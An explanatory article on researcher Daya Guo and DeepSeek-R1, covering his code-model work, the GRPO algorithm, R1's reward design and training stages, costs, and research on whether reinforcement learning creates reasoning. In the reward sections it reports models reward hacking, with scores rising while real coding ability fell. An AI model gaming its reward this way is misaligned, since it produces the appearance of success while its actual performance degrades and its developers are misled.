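# Daya Guo and DeepSeek-R1: reasoning trained by reinforcement learning

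## Who Daya Guo is and what he worked on

DeepSeek-R1 is a language model that the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released in January 2025. It writes out its reasoning at length before it answers, and DeepSeek trained that reasoning largely by rewarding correct final answers. On the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong secondary-school students, R1 was right 79.8% of the time on a single attempt. This was about level with OpenAI's o1 at the time, though later models have far surpassed both.

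Daya Guo (郭达雅), a Chinese researcher born in 1994, is listed first on the paper that describes R1. He spent most of his earlier career on models that read and write code. DeepSeek credits him and his colleague Peiyi Wang with creating R1-Zero, the experimental model that laid the foundation for R1. In 2026 he left for ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

### Base models, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

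A base model is a neural network trained only to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous amount of text. It can continue almost any document plausibly, but has no particular tendency to answer questions. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens and has 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), of which 37 billion are active for any one token.

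Developers usually turn a base model into an assistant in two steps. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), which comes second, the model writes its own answers, which are scored, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely.

Suppose the question is how many prime numbers lie below 50. In SFT, the model is trained on a worked solution that ends in 15 and learns to produce similar text. In RL, it might write sixteen attempts. A small program compares each final number with 15, and training then makes the model more likely to produce attempts like those that ended in 15, whatever method they used. The text a model writes before its answer is called its chain of thought.

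SFT can only be as good as its examples. *DeepSeek-R1* argues that human solutions often leave out the reflection and checking a model needs to learn from. This is why R1-Zero was trained with RL directly from the base model, without SFT.

Scoring is the hard part of RL. The score for a chatbot's tone or helpfulness has to approximate human taste. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts this with mathematics and code, where answers can be verified and the reward can be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

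### From semantic parsing to code

Guo studied at Sun Yat-sen University from 2014, first for a bachelor's degree and then a doctorate, which he finished in June 2023. The doctorate was a joint programme with Microsoft Research Asia, where he had been an intern since 2017. Tech Buzz China's *GUO Daya (郭达雅)* (2026) lists his supervisors as Jian Yin at the university and Ming Zhou at Microsoft. It also lists three consecutive wins in Tencent's advertising-algorithm competition, from 2019 to 2021.

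His early papers were on semantic parsing, which translates ordinary language into something a computer can execute. Dialog-to-Action (2018) turned the questions in a conversation into formal queries and ran them against a large knowledge base.

From 2020 his work shifted to program code. The dblp bibliography page *Daya Guo* lists him as second author of CodeBERT, a model trained on code and natural language, and as first author of its successor, GraphCodeBERT (2021). CodeBERT treated a program as a string of tokens, like a sentence. GraphCodeBERT added data flow, a record of where each variable gets its value. In the line "total = price + tax", for example, the value of "total" comes from "price" and "tax". These links stay the same even if a programmer renames every variable, so they carry information about what the program does that the names may hide.

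During pretraining, the model received the variables alongside the code. A filter on its attention (the mechanism by which a network relates one part of its input to another) followed the links, so that a variable could draw on the variables that supplied its value. Besides the usual task of guessing hidden tokens, the model had to predict links that the researchers had removed and match each variable to the place in the code where it occurs. The team preferred data flow to a program's full syntax tree partly because data flow is simpler and less deeply nested.

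UniXcoder (2022) was a single model that could switch between reading the whole input at once, which suits searching or classifying code, and working from left to right, which suits writing it. LongCoder (2023) reduced the computation needed for long source files. In a standard network, the computation for attention grows with the square of the input length. LongCoder instead let each token attend mainly to its neighbours and kept a small set of positions visible throughout, including the lines that import other code or define functions.

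### The DeepSeek code models

Guo joined DeepSeek in July 2023, a month after finishing his doctorate. Some sources give the date as July 2024, which cannot be right because he is the first-listed author on the company's DeepSeek-Coder paper from January 2024.

DeepSeek-Coder was a family of models with 1.3 to 33 billion parameters, trained from scratch on 2 trillion tokens. Earlier code models mostly learned from files in isolation, although real software is spread over many files that call one another. The DeepSeek team worked out which files in a repository depend on which, put each file after the ones it relies on, and joined them into one training document. As a result, a function's definition usually appeared in the document before the calls to it.

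The team also trained the models to fill gaps. In fill-in-the-middle training, a program cuts a document into three pieces and moves the middle one to the end, so the model has to predict it from the text before and after. Programmers need this kind of completion when they are editing the middle of a file. In the team's tests, training this way on every document gave the best gap-filling but weakened ordinary left-to-right completion, so they used it on half of the documents.

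The resulting models outperformed the other open code models of early 2024. They also beat OpenAI's closed models Codex and GPT-3.5, but not GPT-4.

DeepSeek-Coder-V2 followed in June 2024, with Guo among four core contributors. This time the team started from a partly trained copy of DeepSeek-V2, the company's general model, and trained it on another 6 trillion tokens. The paper reported results on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks that matched or beat those of GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro, the leading closed models of that spring. It also reported that the model followed instructions less well than GPT-4 Turbo and did poorly on complex tasks such as repairing real software, so the comparable results were on short, self-contained problems.

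Guo is listed on most of DeepSeek's other main papers of the period, including DeepSeekMath, which introduced the RL algorithm later used for R1, and the V2 and V3 reports, which have long author lists. He was second author of DeepSeek-Prover (May 2024), which generated large numbers of formal proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. He returned to the subject with DeepSeek-Prover-V2 in April 2025, according to the listing *Daya Guo* on csauthors.net.

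This line of work offered R1 a supply of problems whose answers a machine can check. Tests can show whether a program works without anyone having to read it. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that, during training, a compiler ran the model's solutions to programming-contest problems against prepared test cases, while mathematics problems required a final answer in a fixed format that a rule could compare with the known one. Checking also has to be quick. The paper attributes the small amount of RL that R1 received on software engineering to slow evaluation, and reports no great improvement over DeepSeek-V3 in that area.

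### Who did what on R1

*DeepSeek-R1* lists eighteen core contributors and then a much longer second group, each sorted by first name, so Daya comes before Dejian and Haowei. His position is therefore little evidence that he led the project, although citations shorten the paper to "Guo et al." and Tech Buzz China introduces him as its first author and R1's lead researcher. A Nature Asia press release mistakenly credited the study to "Zhen Zhang and colleagues", after the last person on the contributor list.

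The paper's contribution statement is a better guide. It assigns the main pieces of work as follows.

| Work | People credited |
|---|---|
| Showing that rewards for outcomes alone bring out long chains of thought; creating R1-Zero | Daya Guo and Peiyi Wang, equally |
| Proposing the RL algorithm GRPO and writing its first version; rule-based rewards for mathematics | Junxiao Song |
| Refining GRPO | Peiyi Wang and Runxin Xu |
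| Data, rewards and evaluation for code | Qihao Zhu, Z.F. Wu and Dejian Yang |
| Data, rewards and evaluation for mathematics | Zhihong Shao, Zhibin Gou and Junxiao Song |
| Overseeing the final training phase | Zhibin Gou, Daya Guo and Ruoyu Zhang |
| Leading the smaller distilled models, trained on R1's outputs | Zhibin Gou |

The statement adds that Guo helped keep RL stable on mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3, which use only part of the network for each token. It does not list him on the code team, despite his background in code. Two of that team's three members, Zhu and Yang, had been his co-authors on both DeepSeek-Coder papers. His part in R1 was therefore to work on the central experiment and run the training, while the code expertise came largely from colleagues.

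Palomar (2025), in *My former PhD student Junxiao Song pushing the limits with DeepSeek*, agrees that Song proposed GRPO, but also credits Song with the R1 pipelines that removed the need for supervised fine-tuning, which overlaps with the work that the team's statement credits to Guo and Wang. The two claims may be compatible, since R1-Zero was trained with Song's algorithm. Where they conflict, the team's statement deserves more weight because it describes everyone's contributions, whereas Palomar was celebrating one former student.

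Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, is the corresponding author on the journal version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. He is therefore the contact for the paper, but we can't infer from this who ran the experiments.

### From preprint to journal

The paper has three versions. DeepSeek posted the first as a preprint in January 2025, together with the model. *Nature* published a revised version on 17 September 2025. In January 2026 the team replaced the preprint with a much longer one, which includes the contribution statement and much of the journal's supplementary material.

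R1 was probably the first major language model to go through peer review. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* reports that, in response, the team toned down language that made the model sound human and gave more detail on technical methods, the kinds of data used and the model's safety. The supplement also disclosed the cost of training R1 for the first time.

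The referees raised the suspicion that DeepSeek had trained R1 on the output of OpenAI's models, which press reports had attributed to researchers at OpenAI. DeepSeek's researchers replied that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from those models. They accepted that the base model had been trained on web text, which would have included whatever AI-written text was already online. Lewis Tunstall, a referee from the AI company Hugging Face, told Scientific American that he could not be completely sure. He thought the explanation was unnecessary, though, because other laboratories' replications suggested that the method worked without OpenAI's output.

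DeepSeek did not publish its training data with the article, so reviewers relied on the company's word and indirect evidence for this part of the review. At least one academic thought the journal's scrutiny also fell short in other ways. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper*, a post on Springer Nature's community site, introduces a critical review of the study's methods, ethical governance and scientific claims, and raises the question of what standards should apply when a large model is presented as a scientific achievement.

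### The move to ByteDance

Guo left DeepSeek in March 2026. He reportedly left because he wanted to work on agents (systems that pursue a goal by planning steps and using tools), which DeepSeek considered a lower priority than he did. *DeepSeek产品部，交给了一个量化交易员*, an October 2026 commentary from TMTPost, gives this reason and adds, citing the Chinese business outlet LatePost, that he had been thinking of leaving since the second half of 2025. Alibaba and Tencent had also approached him, but he chose Seed, ByteDance's AI research team. 冯 (2026), in *DeepSeek无人创业*, says he arrived in April and describes him as one of the people in charge of agents there. Several other DeepSeek researchers had left in the preceding months, though 冯 does not consider the company's loss of core staff especially high.

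Wang (2026), in *ByteDance Hires Top AI Researcher From DeepSeek*, relayed LatePost's report, from unnamed sources, that Guo's total compensation could average 100 million yuan ($14.7 million) a year, depending on the value of stock options. Li Liang, a vice-president at ByteDance's Douyin Group, denied talk of an annual salary near that sum. Yicai Global (2026) reported Li as saying that everyone who joins Seed gets the same structure of cash plus options that vest over four years, with no special terms. Li's description gives no amount, so it does not settle what the options might be worth.

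DeepSeek has since moved towards the work Guo reportedly left to do. In May, Chow (2026) reported in *DeepSeek adds former Jane Street engineer to harness team* that the company had hired Cui Tianyi for the group that builds harnesses, the software that turns a model into a working agent. Cui has run a new product department since October, according to TMTPost.

Guo has little public record outside his papers. He has described his long-term aim as artificial general intelligence that changes how computers interact with people and handle complex tasks. No statement by him on AI safety or governance has surfaced, although he may have discussed them in little-noticed talks or posts. The ethics and safety passages in the R1 paper were written on behalf of a team of well over a hundred people, so they can't be taken as his personal views.

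## How R1-Zero and R1 were trained

DeepSeek trained both R1-Zero and R1 with a reinforcement learning (RL) algorithm called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). For R1, the company alternated RL with supervised fine-tuning.

### How GRPO works

*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, a variant of Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO) that uses fewer computing resources. PPO is an RL algorithm widely used for language models. Both algorithms compare each reward with a baseline, so that a correct answer is reinforced strongly if the model usually gets the question wrong, but only slightly if it nearly always gets it right.

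PPO takes its baseline from a value model, a second neural network that predicts at each token how much reward the finished answer will receive. The value model is usually about as large as the language model, so it adds heavily to the memory and computation needed. The reward is also hard to predict because it comes only at the end, and a model that reasons at length may retract what it wrote earlier, so a partial answer is poor evidence of the outcome.

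GRPO has no value model. The language model writes a group of answers to the same question, and their average reward serves as the baseline. Each answer then gets an advantage, a number that sets how strongly training pushes the model towards that answer or away from it:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean) / std

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer i, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the rewards in the group.

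Suppose the model writes 16 answers to a question and 4 are correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each correct answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each wrong one gets −0.58. Correct answers count for more when they are rarer, so if only one of the 16 were correct, it would get +3.87. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that question.

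The advantage applies to the whole answer, so if a solution contains a mistaken step but ends in the right number, training reinforces the mistaken step too.

To save time, R1-Zero generated 8,192 answers in one go, and training then made 16 updates using 512 of them each. By the later updates, the model was no longer quite the one that had written the answers. GRPO allows for this with a ratio, ρᵢ, which is the probability of the answer under the current model divided by its probability under the model that wrote it. Training maximises the average over the group of:

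min(ρᵢAᵢ, clip(ρᵢ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε)Aᵢ) − βD

The clip function limits the ratio to between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. Once a good answer is 1 + ε times as likely as before, making it more likely doesn't increase the objective any further. Nor does making a bad answer less likely once its ratio has fallen below 1 − ε. This keeps a single batch from changing the model too much. Shao and colleagues compute the ratio for each token and average over the answer, whereas *DeepSeek-R1* writes it for the whole answer.

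In R1's first RL stage, the team set the clipping parameter ε to 10, which is very loose. The upper limit on the probability ratio was 11, and the lower limit had no effect because the ratio can't be negative. According to the paper, a lower ε can cut off the training signal for many tokens and hurt performance, while a higher one may make training unstable.

The last term, βD, penalizes the model for drifting from a reference model, an earlier copy of itself. D = x − log x − 1, where x is the answer's probability under the reference model divided by its probability under the current one. D is zero when the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. The coefficient β was 0.04 in DeepSeekMath but only 0.001 for R1-Zero. The R1 team also replaced the reference with the latest model every 400 steps, so the model could change a lot over thousands of steps. PPO usually subtracts its drift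 penalty from the reward at every token, so the penalty adds up over a long answer. *DeepSeek-R1* suggests that this may discourage the model from writing at length.

Shao and colleagues tested GRPO on a 7-billion-parameter model already trained on worked mathematical solutions. They used about 144,000 questions and sampled 64 answers to each. Accuracy rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. It also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese test which was not a source of questions for the RL.

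These gains don't establish that GRPO learns better than PPO. *DeepSeek-R1* compares the two directly on MATH, using a 16-billion-parameter code model. PPO did considerably worse than GRPO when a setting called λ was at its usual value of 0.95, but nearly matched it when λ was 1.0. At 1.0, PPO relies on the final reward and uses the value model only as a baseline, which is close to what GRPO does. GRPO's main advantages are therefore that it needs less memory and less tuning.

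### Choosing the rewards

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of an accuracy reward and a format reward, weighted equally. The accuracy reward came from the fixed checks on mathematical answers and programs. The format reward was for putting the reasoning between two markers that separated it from the answer. The instructions in the prompt were to give reasoning followed by an answer, and they included no advice on how to reason.

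The team's questions for reinforcement learning included 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in competitive programming, 22,000 multiple-choice questions in science and 15,000 logic problems. It left out mathematical proofs because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct.

For reasoning tasks, the team decided against using reward models, which are neural networks trained to score answers, because it had found them prone to reward hacking in large-scale RL. Retraining them to close the loopholes also takes more computation and complicates the process. *DeepSeek-R1* includes a graph in which the reward keeps rising while the model's performance on Codeforces, a programming-contest site, falls. However, the reward in that graph came from a model that scored helpfulness, so the graph shows that optimising a flawed score can damage reasoning but doesn't test a reward model built for mathematics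 or code.

Seven months before R1's release, some of the same people had made the opposite choice in *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2024). They had test cases for every programming problem but worried that some problems had too few to catch every error, so a faulty program could pass and earn full reward. They trained a reward model on the compiler's results and used its scores instead. On the team's own sets of LeetCode problems (exercises of the kind used in programming interviews), training with these scores clearly outperformed training with the raw pass-or-fail signal.

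The two findings can both be right. A reward model can compensate for gaps in the tests, while a longer run gives the language model more chances to exploit errors in the reward model. A fixed check also depends on the quality of its test cases. While preparing programming data for R1, the team had an earlier DeepSeek model write programs that generated test cases for contest problems. The team discarded tests that correct submissions failed, then selected ones that exposed faulty submissions.

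The team also tried reward models that score each step of the reasoning. Shao and colleagues had found that step-by-step scores worked better than scores for the final answer alone. But the R1 team found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to tell whether a given step was correct, and the scoring model again led to reward hacking. Such models were still good at ranking finished answers, but in large-scale RL their benefit was small relative to the extra computation.

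Another failed attempt used Monte Carlo tree search, the method behind the Go program AlphaGo. The team broke answers into parts and explored different continuations, using a value model to guide the search. Text allows vastly more continuations than a board game allows moves, so the team capped the number of branches, but the search could then get stuck on mediocre solutions. It was also hard to train a value model that could judge each step well enough for the language model to keep improving. *DeepSeek-R1* says these failures don't prove either approach unworkable.

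### The R1-Zero run

R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps. At each step, it generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, for a total of 512 answers per step and about 5.3 million over the run. Its average accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. When the team sampled several answers to each question and took the most common one, accuracy reached 86.7%. Average accuracy on the hardest of the five levels in the MATH benchmark rose from about 55% to 90%.

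The team doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at step 8,200. Accuracy and answer length both jumped at that point, so some of the late improvement came from the higher limit.

The size of the base model mattered too. In early experiments with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters, answers grew longer but became repetitive, and AIME scores did not meaningfully improve. The team saw substantial gains only with models of 32, 230 and 671 billion parameters. However, RL on Qwen2-Math-7B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, produced a score of 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the standard instruction-tuned version.

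R1-Zero worked poorly as a general assistant. Its reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between Chinese and English. It scored 24.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge compares answers to everyday requests. DeepSeek-V3, the ordinary assistant built on the same base model, scored 70.0%.

### From R1-Zero to R1

For R1, the team began with a cold start, a round of SFT on a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. The team sampled solutions from R1-Zero and kept those with correct answers and a readable format. Human annotators rewrote some of the reasoning in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more that way, and people checked the results. The examples favoured the first person, which is partly why R1 often writes "I" where R1-Zero wrote "we" or avoided pronouns. *DeepSeek-R1* warns that this may make users trust the model too much, and says the style mainly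 reflects the developers' choices, not human-like intelligence.

The first RL stage came next and used much the same settings as R1-Zero's run. The team added a reward for language consistency, equal to the share of words in the chain of thought that were in the intended language. In a separate experiment on a 7-billion-parameter model, this reward kept the language stable, left mathematics scores about the same and slightly lowered coding scores. The team accepted the lower coding scores for better readability.

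Next, the team used the resulting model to build a much larger SFT dataset. The model wrote several solutions to each problem, and the team kept about 600,000 that were correct, readable and didn't mix languages. When a simple rule couldn't compare a solution with the reference answer, DeepSeek-V3 judged it. The team then added about 200,000 examples of other work, such as writing, translation and factual questions, some from DeepSeek-V3's training data. It fine-tuned DeepSeek-V3-Base afresh on the combined set of roughly 800,000 examples.

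The second RL stage lasted 1,700 steps. Reasoning questions kept their rule-based rewards. The team added general requests, scored by reward models for helpfulness and safety, only for the last 400 steps, because it found that longer training on these scores could lead to reward hacking. To train the helpfulness model, the team had DeepSeek-V3 compare pairs of answers four times each, with the answers in random order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. It also matched the lengths of winning and losing answers across the dataset so that the reward model would not learn to favour long ones. During RL, the helpfulness model scored only the final response, not the reasoning before it.

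The team tested the model after each stage. In the table, GPQA Diamond is a set of graduate-level science questions, CNMO is a Chinese mathematics olympiad for secondary school students, Aider-Polyglot tests code editing in several languages, and IF-Eval measures whether a model follows explicit instructions. All figures are percentages except the Codeforces rating, which works like a chess rating.

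| Benchmark | R1-Zero | After cold start | After first RL | After 800,000 examples | R1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 77.9 | 59.0 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 79.8 |
| CNMO 2024 | 88.1 | 58.0 | 73.9 | 77.3 | 78.8 |
| GPQA Diamond | 75.8 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 71.2 | 71.5 |
| Codeforces rating | 1444 | 1534 | 1687 | 1746 | 2029 |
| Aider-Polyglot | 12.2 | 6.7 | 25.6 | 44.8 | 53.3 |
| IF-Eval | 46.6 | 71.7 | 72.0 | 78.1 | 83.3 |
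| AlpacaEval 2.0 | 24.7 | 50.1 | 55.8 | 62.1 | 87.6 |

The cold start made the model much better at following instructions but lowered its AIME score by 19 points. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the drop to the small number of examples. Later stages recovered the AIME score, but R1 still scored lower than R1-Zero on GPQA and CNMO. This fits the team's original hypothesis that human patterns of reasoning can limit a model. A simpler possible explanation is that R1 had less RL. Its training took well under half as many GPU-hours as R1-Zero's, and its first RL stage kept the shorter answer limit throughout. The published results aren't enough to distinguish between these explanations.

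The last stage trained on helpfulness scores and, as expected, brought the largest gains on AlpacaEval. The paper calls the improvements in code and mathematics at this stage marginal. That is true of AIME, but the Codeforces rating rose by 283 points.

In the team's comparison with OpenAI's o1, R1 was slightly ahead on AIME 2024 (79.8% against 79.2%) and slightly behind on Codeforces (2029 against 2061). It trailed by more on GPQA (71.5% against 75.7%) and on SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts (30.1% against 47.0%). Most of o1's scores came from OpenAI's own reports because the team had difficulty accessing the model from mainland China.

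Test questions may also have leaked into the training data. The team removed texts that shared a run of ten tokens with a test question, but this filter can't catch paraphrases. The 2025 AIME is a better test because it took place after R1's release. R1 scored 75% on it and o1 scored 80%, so most of R1's ability carried over to new problems.

### Distillation

The team also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. It did not apply RL to these distilled models. Even the smallest scored 28.9% on AIME 2024, ahead of GPT-4o at 9.3% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 16.0%, though it was well behind both on graduate-level science.

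To test whether RL alone could match distillation, the team trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model with RL for more than 10,000 steps. It scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, while the distilled model of the same size scored 72.6%. Distillation also took far less compute for the small model, but it depended on a stronger model that was already trained. *DeepSeek-R1* concludes that going beyond existing abilities may still require larger base models and more RL.

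### What the training cost

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that training took 147,000 GPU-hours on Nvidia H800 chips, or $294,000 at an assumed rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. R1-Zero took 101,000 of those hours, R1 took 41,000, and creating the SFT data took 5,000. The R1-Zero run used 512 chips for a little over eight days.

This excludes the base model, which cost far more. DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) gives a total of 2.788 million H800 hours for DeepSeek-V3, or $5.576 million at the same price. The base model accounts for about $5.57 million of this. DeepSeek spent the other 5,000 or so hours turning it into the V3 assistant, which helped to prepare R1's training data. Adding R1-Zero and R1 brings the total to roughly $5.87 million.

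These cost figures cover only the listed training runs. The V3 figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, and the R1 figure doesn't list the team's preparatory work with a smaller model on another type of chip. Both figures assume rented chips and don't show what DeepSeek spent on buying hardware or paying staff.

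## Whether reinforcement learning created the reasoning

The DeepSeek team's central claim about R1-Zero is that nobody taught it how to reason. The team rewarded only correct answers in the right format, and during training the model increasingly checked its work, went back over earlier steps and tried other approaches. *DeepSeek-R1* presents these as habits the model developed by itself. Its conclusion makes the more modest claim that pretrained models already have "substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning (RL) can unlock given hard questions, a reliable way to check answers and enough computation. The team also acknowledges that the base model's pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, so the model had already seen many examples of worked reasoning.

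Both statements can be true if RL mostly made existing habits more common. Researchers disagree about how much it added beyond that.

### The "aha moment"

The team's best-known evidence is an answer the model gave partway through the training run. While solving an equation with nested square roots, it stopped and wrote, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then started going through the problem again.

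The team also counted how often the model used ten words that three people had picked as signs of reflection. The list included "wait", "verify" and "mistake", but also common words like "however" and "but". The count rose five- to sevenfold during training. "Wait" was nearly absent at first, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000.

The late spike is hard to interpret because it came at about the time the team doubled the limit on answer length, at step 8,200. Longer answers have more room for every word. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared the base model with the finished R1-Zero on MATH benchmark questions. Correct answers averaged 621 characters from the base model and 4,965 from R1-Zero, an eightfold increase. Use of the ten reflective words grew by less than that, so they may not have become a larger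 share of the text. This comparison is rough, since the two teams used different sets of answers. Length also can't fully explain the rise of "wait", which the model almost never used at first.

Liu and colleagues also looked for reflection in R1-Zero's base model, DeepSeek-V3-Base. Given 500 MATH questions and R1-Zero's prompt, it already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and suggested verifying the problem. Nearly all the other base models they tested behaved similarly. To count cases of reflection, they searched for phrases such as "double-check" and also had another language model judge the responses, because each method alone made mistakes. For example, the search picked up "check again" in a solution that was only trying one number after another.

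A question counted as showing reflection if at least one of eight answers included reflection. The results therefore show that the base model could reflect, but not that it often did. R1-Zero reflected more often.

R1-Zero's answers were not reliably more accurate when it reflected. For each question on which it had reflected at least once in eight tries, Liu and colleagues sampled 100 answers and compared those with and without reflection. On nearly half of the questions, the reflective answers were no more accurate. This result doesn't show that reflection is useless, because the model may reflect mainly when an attempt is going badly. Reflection could also have helped the model find correct answers during training, which this test didn't measure.

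### Answer length and Dr. GRPO

The DeepSeek team thinks the answers grew longer because the model was learning to think for longer. Liu and colleagues argue that some of the growth may come from a bias in GRPO. The usual version divides the training signal for each answer by the answer's length, so each token in a long answer gets a smaller share.

In the earlier example, 4 of 16 answers are correct and each wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58. That comes to −0.0058 per token if the wrong answer is 100 tokens long, but only −0.00058 if it is 1,000 tokens long. Training therefore discourages each token of the longer answer a tenth as strongly, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Each correct answer has an advantage of +1.73, which comes to +0.0173 per token at 100 tokens and +0.00173 at 1,000, so among correct answers the bias favours short ones.

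Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") divides by a constant instead, so tokens in the two wrong answers get equal weight. It also removes the division by the standard deviation of the rewards, since that division gives extra weight to questions the model almost always or almost never gets right.

Liu and colleagues compared GRPO and Dr. GRPO on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers got longer under both as the reward rose. With GRPO, they kept getting longer even as the improvement slowed, while Dr. GRPO limited their length. It also made wrong answers much shorter without lowering accuracy.

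The bias probably explains only part, if any, of what happened in R1-Zero. It favours shorter correct answers, yet R1-Zero's correct answers became eight times as long. The formula printed in *DeepSeek-R1* also doesn't divide by length, although the one in DeepSeekMath does, so it isn't clear that R1-Zero's training had this bias.

### Sharpening or new ability

A model's average accuracy can rise because the model becomes more reliable on problems it could already solve occasionally, or because it learns to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers try to tell these apart with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

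Suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each of ten problems. After RL, it solves eight of them half the time and never solves the other two. Its pass@1, the average accuracy of a single answer, has risen from 2% to 40%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model would solve about 92% of the problems and the RL-trained model only 80%. RL would have made the model far more useful while narrowing the range of problems it can solve.

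Yue, Chen and colleagues reported this pattern in April 2025 in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They compared Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 base models of 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters with RL-trained versions of each on six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K, MATH and AIME 2024. The RL-trained models led at k = 1, but the base models overtook them once k reached the tens or hundreds. On the Minerva benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 points ahead at k = 128. Tests on programming and visual problems gave similar results, though most of those models had instruction training before RL.

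The effect grew as training went on. Yue and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 2,000 competition problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Qwen2.5-7B | pass@1 (%) | pass@256 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| After 150 steps | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| After 300 steps | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| After 450 steps | 28.3 | 63.9 |

On AIME 2024, an RL-trained 7-billion-parameter model solved 19 of the 30 problems at least once. Its base model solved those 19 and four more. In a check of only two problems, the base model also assigned high probability to the RL-trained model's answers, which suggests it could have produced them itself. By contrast, a model of the same size that DeepSeek had distilled from R1 scored consistently above its base as the number of attempts per problem increased. Yue and colleagues conclude that distillation can bring in new reasoning from a stronger model, while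 current RL methods mostly help a model find solutions it could already produce.

DeepSeek's own researchers had reported a similar result in February 2024. Shao and colleagues, including Guo, found that RL on DeepSeekMath improved the accuracy of a majority vote among several answers but not pass@k. They thought RL made the model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, without improving its fundamental capabilities. They suggested this might be because they had taken questions only from the earlier fine-tuning data and used a simple sampling method.

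Yue and colleagues' results don't transfer directly to R1-Zero. The researchers didn't test R1-Zero or its base model, which is about twenty times the size of the largest model they tested, and their training run lasted 450 steps, compared with 10,400 for R1-Zero. The pattern also didn't hold in every test. When they tried six RL algorithms on Qwen2.5-7B, all six versions scored slightly above the base model on MATH at k = 256.

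Even if RL only makes a model more likely to give correct answers it could already produce, that can help users a lot, because they usually can't tell which of 256 answers is right. Picking the most common answer doesn't provide the same gain. The DeepSeek team found that doing this with 64 answers raised GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 only from 9.3% to 13.4%.

### Replies to the pass@k results

One objection is that pass@k counts lucky guesses. Answers on the AIME are whole numbers below 1,000, so a model with hundreds of attempts may hit the right one through faulty reasoning. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed a stricter measure that counts an answer only if the reasoning is also correct. They used a small DeepSeek model to judge the reasoning and checked its reliability by hand.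 On this measure, DAPO-Qwen-32B, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-32B, beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues, who scored only the final answers, had found that the base model overtook the DAPO model on AIME 2024.

Yue and colleagues had also considered whether the base model was guessing, so they read the reasoning behind its correct answers to some of the hardest problems. On GSM8K, the model solved 25 problems on which its average accuracy was below 5%, and 24 of them had at least one sound solution. On AIME 2024, five out of six problems had one, leaving aside one unclear case. The samples are small, but they show that luck doesn't account for all of the base model's success.

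Programming should give clearer evidence, because a program is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests by chance. The results conflict, however. Yue and colleagues found the same crossover in programming as in mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) reports that RL brought a 5% gain on a recent set of programming problems at k = 128, whereas the gain on AIME 2025 shrank from 8.3% at k = 8 to 1.2% at k = 128. That model had learned from worked solutions before RL, so the result is weak evidence about RL applied directly to a base model.

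Wen and colleagues also offer a proof that GRPO favours sound reasoning on average, even though it checks only the answer. The main assumption is that sound reasoning leads to the right answer more often than faulty reasoning does. Suppose a quarter of a model's attempts are soundly reasoned, and that 90% of these reach the right answer, compared with 20% of the rest. In a large group, the average advantage is then about +1.08 for sound attempts and −0.36 for faulty ones. Training reinforces some faulty attempts that happen to reach the right answer, but sound reasoning still becomes more common. This doesn't settle the dispute, because the proof is about making sound reasoning more frequent in a model that already produces some.

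Another possibility is that the RL runs were too short or explored too little. *ProRL* (2025) argues that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. The decline over 450 steps in Yue and colleagues' experiment is evidence against this, but a much longer and more varied run might still have recovered. *Unlocking Reasoning Capabilities in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning Exploration* (2025) found that the base model overtook ordinary GRPO on AIME 2025, while a variant designed to explore more widely had the highest accuracy at k = 1,024. The algorithm may therefore cause some of the limit.

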